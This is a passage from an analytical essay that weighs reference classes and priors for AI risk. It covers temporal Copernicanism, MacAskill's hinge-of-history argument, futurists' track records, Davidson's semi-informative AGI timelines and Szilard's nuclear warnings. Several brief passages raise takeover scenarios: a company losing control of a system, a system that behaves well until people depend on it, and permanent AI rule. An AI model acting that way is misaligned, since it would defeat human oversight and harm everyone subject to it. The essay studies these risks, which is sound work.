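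The psychological argument is a good reason to ignore the feeling, but it doesn't affect other kinds of evidence. The arithmetic depends on a further assumption, that important events are as likely to fall in one century as in any other. Cosmologists can defend the equivalent assumption about space because matter is spread evenly on the largest scales, so any region can be compared with an average. In *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, Ćirković and Balbi (2019) argue that time has no such average, and so no typical moment, because the universe evolves. All of a galaxy's ordinary matter was gas before any stars formed, for example, and almost none of it will be in the distant future.

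Ćirković and Balbi add that this is no reason to believe that one's own times are paramount. They also allow that assuming typicality can make sense within a limited span, and deBoer limits his assumption to human history. But human history also has a direction, so a century in which a few million foragers made stone tools is not interchangeable with one in which billions of people built computers and hydrogen bombs.

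### Calendar time, people or growth

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the chance of an event falling within a given lifetime should be calculated differently for different kinds of event. Asteroids strike at random in calendar time, so there is a 0.033% chance that the largest impact in human history falls within a given 100-year life. A great playwright is more likely to appear in a period with more people, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, a figure that deBoer himself cites to show how few of us live in the present. The chance of new weapons and inventions depends on the pace of technological and economic advance.

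Alexander supports this with two coincidences. Humanity's closest brush with self-destruction in 300,000 years was probably the false alarm of a nuclear attack that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983, and the biggest climate shock is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime. These examples are as hand-picked as the coffee houses, and Alexander concedes in a footnote that a climate shift 130,000 years ago was larger, though slower. Even without a fair sample, though, nuclear war was clearly more likely in the 20th century than in a prehistoric one.

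Measuring technological advance is harder. Alexander starts with the world economy, which grew from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during deBoer's life. That is two thirds of all the growth there has ever been, but by this measure a slightly better tractor today could count for more than the invention of farming. Alexander therefore prefers logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight, and says that about 20% of all growth on this scale happened in deBoer's lifetime. He doesn't say how large the economy was at the start. To get 20%, it must have been about $0.5 trillion:

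ln(120/40) / ln(120/0.5) ≈ 1.10 / 5.48 ≈ 20%.

If it was $5 billion instead, the same formula gives 11%.

deBoer had objected that progress slowed after about 1970, and that modern inventions matter less than sanitation or electricity did. Alexander responds by switching to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, which does show the slowdown. He estimates by eye from a published paper that deBoer's lifetime still contains about 15% of its logarithmic growth. He takes 15% as his best guess for the chance that the greatest single advance so far falls within one's lifetime.

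The economist Robin Hanson defines the "singularity" as an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Two such changes have happened, so Alexander doubles the 15% and puts the chance of one in our lifetime at about 30%. Doubling slightly overstates the result, since the chance of at least one success in two independent tries at 15% is 28%. The larger problem is that the 15% describes the past, and using it as a forecast assumes that the coming decades will see about as much growth as the last four did. Growth is also partly an effect of the revolutions Alexander is trying to predict, so rapid growth since 1800 could simply be a result of the last one. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was three or four lifetimes ago, which fits a 30% chance per lifetime, but the agricultural revolution came roughly 100 lifetimes before that.

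The table applies Alexander's doubling to all three measures, followed by the likelihood ratio of 20 used earlier.

| Events fall evenly across | Share of history in one lifetime | Chance of a change on the scale of farming or industry | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 0.033% | about 0.07% | about 1.3% |
| People | 7% | 14% | about 77% |
| Productivity growth (log) | 15% | 30% | about 90% |

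I'm not confident that the last row is accurate to the nearest ten points, but the first row is clearly wrong for technology, because nobody could have started an industrial revolution in most of those 3,000 lifetimes.

Alexander is much less sure about catastrophe than about transformation. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime. That figure assumes that the world ends tomorrow, so it is not the probability that it will. If humanity lasts for millions of years, only a tiny share of people will see the end. Alexander recognises this problem and puts a question mark after the 7%.

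Alexander suspects that physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument" could close it. Suppose humanity is equally likely to number 200 billion or 200 trillion people in total. A woman then learns that she is among the first 100 billion. That is true of half the people in the short history but only one in 2,000 in the long one, so the odds move to 1,000 to 1 in favour of an early end. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* shows how the effect can disappear. If she was more likely to exist in a history with more people, she should have started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the long history, and the two factors cancel. Philosophers still disagree about whether to make that correction, so Alexander's 7% remains a guess.

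### A random draw from everyone who will ever live

William MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, gave a more careful version of the skeptical argument, which counts people instead of years and includes future people. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill questions the hypothesis that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it, because he wants to know whether altruists should give their money away now or save it for later generations.

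His prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland, and he applies the same reasoning to influence. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, and settling even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way could bring the number of future people to a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. With only 100 trillion people to come, it would be 1 in 100 million.

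A claim with a tiny prior can still be credible. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet people rightly believe the order they see. MacAskill replies that the hinge hypothesis is more like dealing every suit in perfect sequence, where the obvious explanation is that nobody shuffled the deck. Likewise, if we seem to be among the most influential people ever, the obvious explanation is that we have reasoned badly. Others have made this mistake, including Li Si, an adviser to the state of Qin, who told his ruler that the chance to unify China was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

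Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill compares this with the ratio of about 3 from a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, and with the ratio of 100 that statisticians call decisive. He thought the arguments about AI, which were informal and had received little outside criticism, could not provide a ratio anywhere near that large.

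Ratios of that size can come from ordinary evidence, though. Alexander points out that only 0.05% of people are born in Los Angeles, but anyone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should be nearly certain that they were. The long-run effects of AI, however, are much harder to discern than a sign.

MacAskill also argues from the growth of knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and had no idea how long humanity might last or how to affect its survival. We know far more and can do more good, and our successors should be able to do more still. He grants, however, that we live unusually early, on a single planet, during exceptional growth. Even 2% annual growth could not last 10,000 years, because the economy would then be 10<sup>19</sup> times its present size for every atom in the galaxy. Anyone who gives a 10% chance that the most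 influential time is one of rapid growth should therefore give at least 10% to the present 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that is 1 in 1,000 per century, far more than 1 in 100 million.

### Mogensen's and Ord's objections

MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that humanity survives. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this departs from Parfit's claim, since Parfit thought our time was decisive precisely because we might not survive it. On MacAskill's definition, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge of history would have no reason to worry about extinction.

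One repair is to require only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. Mogensen shows that the tiny prior then disappears. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, including those now alive, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is 1/*N* if *N* is known. If it isn't, the right prior is the average of 1/*N* over the possibilities, and not 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes

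0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1/77,000,

which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion. The futures with trillions of trillions of people add almost nothing.

The 1 in 77,000 figure is small mainly because most people alive today would not be among the million most influential. The chance of living in the most influential remaining *generation* is at least 10% in this example, because if only one generation is left, it is automatically the most influential. So the prior depends mostly on the probability of an early end, which is what the two sides disagree about. MacAskill can reply that altruists should care most about futures with vast numbers of people. That is a reason to plan around those futures, but it doesn't make an early end less likely.

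Mogensen also doubts the argument from the trend. It relies on our being more influential than everyone before us, which would also be improbable if our place in history were drawn at random. It is also odd to call earlier people less influential, since they shaped everything that later people can do. MacAskill avoids this problem by counting only direct spending, not investment, but Mogensen finds the line between them unclear because an altruist who spends money to improve the distant future seems to be doing both.

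Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, criticised the prior in an exchange over an early draft, arguing that the probability shouldn't be spread evenly when an early event can prevent later ones. Humanity can go extinct in the year 50,000 only if it hasn't already done so, and a permanent lock-in of one group's values would similarly rule out later lock-ins. The probability should therefore be lower for later centuries. Under the rule of succession, 2,000 centuries without such an event give the next century a 1 in 2,002 chance of one. The Beta(0.5, 0.5) version, which Ord prefers, gives 1 in 4,002. Counting people instead of centuries, and assuming that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, raises the figures to roughly 5% and 2.5%.

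MacAskill calls this proposal a red herring. He agrees that our early position matters, but treats it as evidence to weigh after setting the prior. He also objects that Ord's method is very sensitive to the choice of reference class. Counting from the Industrial Revolution, with perhaps three centuries so far, gives a prior of 1 in 5, while counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* gives about 1 in 20,000. The method can also produce contradictions. "Some values get locked in" and "fascist values get locked in" have gone equally long without happening, so the method gives them the same probability, yet the second must be less likely. Ord responds by giving narrower events a lower starting probability, which is sensible but makes the result depend on judgment again.

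Ord and MacAskill are also estimating different things. Ord asks whether a pivotal event will happen this century, and MacAskill asks whether we are the people with the most influence over the future. Ord's question is closer to an AI risk claim.

### Karnofsky's remaining factor of 100

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky treated the skeptical argument as a serious objection to his own view. In 2021, when he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he put the chance that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%. People have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior probability that any one of them is the most important is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that prior falls below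 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky then adjusts for how early we are in history. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and people have already begun exploring the solar system, so he finds it reasonable to expect a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 100. Either way, an average century in that span has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that launches it. He chose these time spans by judgment rather than deriving them from any record.

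He says this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate, but by his own figures of 15% to 30%, the gap is between 150 and 300 times. He needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176 to reach 15% and about 428 to reach 30%. He points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, that growth at the current rate can't continue for more than about another 80 centuries, and that work on AI began only recently. These facts make our century unusual, but the first two describe the same burst of growth, so multiplying a separate ratio for each would count it twice.

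MacAskill has since moved towards Karnofsky's position. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that inside-view reasoning had produced better predictions about COVID-19, solar power and AI than his outside view had. He admitted that this comparison was informal, and remembered successes are a weak test. His better reason is that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so the next five or ten years should contain an unusually large share of all progress towards human-level AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that happened, centuries would be a poor unit for measuring history. But a skeptic doesn't have to assume it will, because AI's effect on the pace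 of progress is part of the dispute.

### A decisive century and a dangerous one

The claim that this is the most important century ever compares it with every other century, but the claim that an AI catastrophe will happen this century makes no such comparison. Suppose a town will stand beside a river for 1,000 years. Before anyone looks at the weather, each year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing the highest flood, and those chances must add up to one. The chance of a flood that tops the town's wall could be 1 in 20 every year, because many years can have one. Karnofsky likewise gave transformative AI about a two in three chance of arriving by 2100, far more than the 15% to 30% chance he gave this century of being the most important.

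Some skeptics and their opponents have settled on bets that avoid the superlative. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000, so the bet favours him if his chance of winning is more than one in six. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. deBoer has offered Alexander a shorter bet, that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as Kling reports in *AI and the Economy*. Both bets would test whether change is fast, and a win for deBoer in 2029 would be little evidence about the rest of the century.

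The claim that AI will cause human extinction differs even more from MacAskill's hypothesis. If AI kills everyone this century, there will be no astronomical number of future people, and the hypothesis is false. A person can therefore consistently give the hypothesis one chance in a billion and extinction by AI one chance in two.

The low prior counts against a more ambitious story, in which AI is likely to cause a catastrophe this century, people alive now can prevent it, and a vast and safe future follows if they do. If all of that is true, some of us are almost certainly among the most influential people ever. MacAskill aims his argument at a story of this kind, which he attributes to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their version, the first superintelligence determines the future of the reachable universe. But someone who rejects the story as a whole still has to choose which part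 to give up. They might decide that the danger returns every century, or that nobody can do much about it, and neither would make AI safer.

Permanent loss of human control is a harder case than extinction. People might live on under AI rule for millions of years, which would make the century in which they lost control decisive for an enormous population. The skeptic's low prior has more force here, though Ord's objection also applies, since permanent loss of control can happen only once.

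## The comparison with past technology forecasts and inventions

Skeptics about AI use two reference classes and often treat them as one. The first is a class of claims, namely technology forecasts. It includes the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's failed 1964 prediction that by 2014 ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two up in the air. The second is a class of events, the invention of technologies such as electricity, which are compared by their effects on the world. The record of forecasts is a reason to doubt that very capable AI will arrive when people say it will, while the record of inventions is a reason to doubt that it will change the world quickly once it is here.

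### AI forecasts since 1956

Muehlhauser (2016) checked, for Open Philanthropy, the common story that AI researchers have been promising human-level machines in 20 years ever since the field began. He read histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field, and 1973.

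Some early predictions were as rash as the story suggests. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years for a computer to beat the reigning champion in a match. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, and that it would set off an "explosion" by designing better machines. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, so his estimate of the remaining wait had grown from about 20 years to about 24.

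Other famous examples look weaker in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and claimed that a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor could, with the right equipment, roam the moon for months.

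The earliest survey dates from 1972. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, all in or near the field, 27% expected adult-human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Even near the height of the hype, nearly three quarters thought it would take more than 20 years, and the largest and most cautious group turned out to be right.

A second boom in the early 1980s centered mostly on "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. One, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. A search for published predictions of human-level AI found only three made from 1971 to 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another that expectations were too high.

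The complaint that "they always say 20 years" therefore describes a few prominent people in one period better than it describes the field. Muehlhauser also examined 65 individual forecasts, about 70% of which came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. These forecasts are far from 65 independent trials, as are the many doomsday dates drawn from the Bible.

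People at the time also had good reasons for doubt. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, whose individual components had no easily described function. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guesses that the optimists might have won him over if he had studied the subject for less than 15 hours, but that 40 hours would probably have put him on Shannon's side. He admits he can't be sure, because he knows how the next 50 years went. If he is right, someone who examined the arguments could have done better than someone who just accepted or discounted the experts' word.

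Most of these failures were errors of timing. A computer did become chess champion, as Simon predicted, but 30 years late. Experts have also expected progress to be slower than it was. According to Planned Obsolescence, advances in language models surprised most of them in 2022 and 2023. *The AI people have been right a lot* describes people who staked their careers on AI a decade ago, which Matthews then thought was a pretty bad bet. Those few successes are no better a sample than a few failures. But errors in both directions give much more reason to spread a forecast over many decades than to push it later.

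### Scoring the futurists

General futurists have left far more predictions to count. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought reasonably hard about technology but were not famous for having been right. He chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, because he vaguely remembered the phrase and looked it up. The firm Arb Research then collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction it could find, and scored each as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

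The table covers predictions with a horizon of at least 30 years. Karnofsky's percentages exclude ambiguous cases, which are counted as misses in the next column. "Hard" predictions are those that Arb rated 4 or 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, ambiguous left out | Share correct, ambiguous as misses | Share of hard predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
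| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov did impressively, Clarke solidly and Heinlein badly. Asimov's hits include his 1964 predictions that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded predictions old enough to judge. He couldn't score many of the futurists because their predictions were too vague or mainly concerned dates still to come. Of the rest, Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. An admirer had credited Kurzweil with 86% on the same list of predictions.

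The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people. Luu's futurists were known for sweeping visions, such as Kurzweil's claim in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The reviewers also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb gave Asimov credit for writing that society "may well" use the computer's ability to foster creativity to the fullest. Luu would have excluded that statement because no outcome could have proved it false. He also counts near misses as misses, but this seems to matter less, since it lowers the three writers' scores in the table by only three to nine percentage points.

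Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu assess. Volunteers rated his 1999 predictions about 2019 and gave almost three times as many "false" or "weakly false" ratings as "true" or "weakly true" ones. Karnofsky called Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the volunteers' ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 came out as plainly true.

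Scorers can disagree even when they use the same rules. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles, using Arb's three-way scale. Ten of the predictions it extracted matched ones in Arb's list, and seven of those got the same score. Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so agreement would probably have been lower otherwise.

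A bigger problem is the lack of baselines showing what score a sensible guesser would have got. Open Philanthropy reviewed long-range forecasting exercises and found that most had none, which makes it hard to say how difficult the predictions were. Luu notes that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the continued use of cochlear implants. If most of a futurist's correct predictions are dull, their overall score will overstate the chance that a bold one comes true. For example, Heinlein got about a third of his predictions right but only 1 of the 17 hard ones that Arb could resolve.

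If Kaku's 3% and Asimov's 44% are used as priors, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the first to about 38% and the second to about 94%. Both priors are far above the one in a million that some arguments from history produce. Karnofsky similarly says that forecasts of transformative AI would deserve serious attention even if they were no better than the Big Three's. He thinks they are better, because people spent thousands of hours on them and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing unless it comes from understanding the subject. The accurate forecasters he found, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their own industry in great detail. But he chose them from memory because they had been accurate, so we can't infer from them how often deep knowledge leads to good forecasts.

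### Electricity and the internet as precedents

The best-known defence of using inventions as the reference class comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). Their *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society. They use the word to mean that AI's effects, which could be large, will come at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people will remain in control of AI.

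The argument depends on separating four stages that headlines tend to merge. In slides for a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product to build simple apps. Finally, people adapt, perhaps by coming to expect software made for them personally. Decades can pass between the first stage and the last. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came around 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines to suit electric power.

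Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm, because regulators and institutions move slowly there. They also distrust benchmarks. A model that passes a law exam shows progress in methods, but lawyers spend little time answering exam questions. If they are right, most of AI's dangers will emerge gradually, and society can respond as they appear. They therefore favour resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, over drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

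Some critics accept the slow timetable but reject the conclusion that AI is a normal technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that the labour market will probably still be recognisable in 2035, but objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that Narayanan seems to expect steady progress over the next few decades towards systems that could replace people in much of what they do. It finds "normal" an odd name for such a technology, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do that.

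Two further replies bear more directly on the comparison. The first is that electrification was slow because people had to work out how to reorganise each factory, whereas sufficiently capable AI could do some of that work itself. This would weaken the main reason for expecting a long delay. The second is that slow diffusion protects only against harms from widespread use. A company could lose control of a system in its own data centre before any hospital or bank had bought it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeoff, but they say their essay states a worldview rather than answering opposing arguments point by point.

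Events up to late 2026 support some of their expectations. Benchmarks still overstate how useful models are. When the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work in November 2026, none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Adoption has also been uneven and not instant. Call centres were an obvious early target for chatbots, yet the data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that their global employment was only 5.3% below its peak of December 2023.

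Recent evidence most strongly challenges the expectation that useful products will lag far behind methods. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Clients may still take years to reorganise their businesses around such agents, as factory owners did with motors. But the earlier stages, which determine when highly capable AI exists, now seem to take a few years at most.

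### Counting years without success

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the history of technology more formally. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked when AGI would arrive, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet appeared. He then asked what that person should have expected in 2021.

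The simplest way to estimate the chance of AGI is to treat each year as a trial and apply the rule of succession. After 64 years without success, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036. But it starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year and implies a 91% chance within the first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Its estimates also depend on the arbitrary choice of trial length, since using months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

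Davidson fixes this by choosing the first-trial probability himself. Call it 1/*N*. In his preferred version, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

Setting *N* to 2 gives the ordinary rule. To find the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials, one multiplies the chances of failure together. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

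The hard part is choosing *N*. Davidson compares AGI with four other classes and asks what first-year chance of success would suit each.

| Comparison class | Suggested first-year chance | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
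| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, he lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, he prefers the cautious figure of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of success within a century. The second class has at most two members with effects on the scale of AGI, and possibly none. The fourth class has the best data, but proving a conjecture has little in common with building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and considers anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable.

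With *N* = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives

16 / (300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%.

Years may be the wrong unit for counting trials because the field was growing quickly, so Davidson tries two others. The first is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He estimates that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, so each year contains more trials than usual. The second is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Computation was becoming cheaper while spending on it rose, which adds still more trials before 2036.

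| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% increase in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His final estimate gives each unit a starting weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 is about 8%, though plausible inputs give anything from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%.

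The estimate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers it from 4.2% to about 0.2%. But very little technological progress took place in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by its share of progress, the whole period before 1956 counts as only 139 trials, and the estimate is 3.1%. Alexander's reply to deBoer, that inventions depend on growth rather than on the number of years that pass, also gives those early years little weight.

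The formula also shows how much the long history of failure should lower estimates of AGI's chances. If AGI had a 1/300 chance in its first year, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. Someone who thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving by 2036 therefore needs a further reason, such as having expected from the start that it would take many centuries. Early optimists who expected success within 20 years should revise their estimates much more, because the failures were surprising given what they expected.

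A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the method, objected that research has no clear "first trial" and that the chance of success on that trial can't be used to estimate the chance on later ones. Davidson agrees that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that the results depend mainly on the inputs. He checked this with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After a few decades, those models agreed with his own to within a factor of two. This answers the objection to the model's structure, but the inputs still come largely from judgment.

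Davidson published the estimate in March 2021, before ChatGPT. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to human abilities, and thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time fell far short. The omission now probably makes them too low. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version will include six more failures, which will lower the chance for the following year from 1/364 to 1/370, however much AI has improved. His cautious scenario for computation also put the cost of the largest training run at $100 million by 2036. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

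The 8% is therefore best used as he intended, as a prior to update. If the progress since 2021 has a likelihood ratio of 20, it raises the 8% to about 63%, and the ends of his range to about 17% and 81%. Nobody has measured that ratio, and people who disagree about what current models can do will also disagree about the ratio.

### Arrival, speed and catastrophe

Forecasting records and Davidson's method bear on when capable AI will arrive, and the history of electricity bears on how far and how fast it will transform the world. None of these is much evidence about catastrophe. Of the two forecasters who earlier both reached about 1.6%, one gave 90% for transformation and 2% for catastrophe, and the other gave 40% for each. If both accepted Davidson's 8% for arrival by 2036, their totals would be about 0.14% and 1.3% respectively. They would still differ by a factor of nine despite agreeing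 on timing, and more research into missed deadlines wouldn't bring them closer.

Futurists have sometimes predicted catastrophe, but too rarely to give a useful rate. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists and thought they were no more accurate than the optimists. His main example is Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and who later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". The example is a fair warning about confident predictions of doom, although Ehrlich was writing about food and population, not a new technology. The early AI forecasters mostly expected benefits. Good thought an intelligence explosion would hand the problems of science to machines and free people from work. Shannon considered what would happen if machines became smarter than people and started to take over, but in 1963 he thought this was a long way off, if it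 ever happened.

Inventions have a longer record, and none has ended human control of the future. Electricity and the internet were never likely to, because neither can make plans or resist the people who run it. Slow adoption helped make electricity safe, since early fires and shocks showed engineers what to fix while few homes had wiring. It would also help with AI systems whose faults show up early and on a small scale, but much less with a system that behaved well until people depended on it.

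## The comparison with expert warnings about new weapons and hazards

Some of the people who warn about AI helped to build it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks. Price (2023) notes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that many leading AI scientists signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. These people have more in common with the physicists who warned about the atomic bomb than with William Miller or Harold Camping. That suggests another reference class, made up of warnings from people with technical knowledge of a new weapon or hazard.

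Price's own example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 the engineers who had designed the seals in its booster rockets argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100.

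Those engineers could name the part, the fault and the temperature. Price accepts that people who warn about AI have no such direct link to the technology they fear, since much of it doesn't exist yet. The closer comparison is with experts who warned about things that nobody had built, or that nobody had seen go wrong.

### Szilard and Rutherford

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". Retellings usually omit that he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) quote the whole sentence in *Nuclear Fission*. The limited claim was right, because the machine his laboratory had used to split lithium atoms the year before used far more energy than it released. Only about one in 100 million of the protons it fired hit its target.

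The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany. On a walk in London, he realised that the neutron, a particle discovered the year before, might do better. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the process would sustain itself. He applied for a patent on this *chain reaction* in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty.

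Szilard didn't know which element would work. He bet on beryllium and later considered indium, but both were wrong. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. About a month later he read that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, and he cabled London to disregard his letter.

Rutherford had fair reasons to be skeptical. The scheme Szilard first brought him relied on charged particles and would have wasted energy, just as the lithium experiment did. Szilard told a friend that Rutherford had thrown him out of his office.

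*New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, summarises Katja Grace's study of how well Szilard did. He was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times more powerful than any earlier explosive, and that such weapons could matter in the war with Germany. He also persuaded other physicists to hold back sensitive results. That effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie insisted on publishing his measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, and the publication led several governments to start weapons programmes.

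*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses Szilard's case to show that someone can see a drastic change coming before most experts do. When Enrico Fermi first heard that a chain reaction might be possible, he answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant the possibility was remote, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

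It is a good story about taking moderate probabilities seriously, but Szilard was one voice among many. Badash and colleagues collected four decades of statements about atomic energy, and eminent scientists appear on every side:

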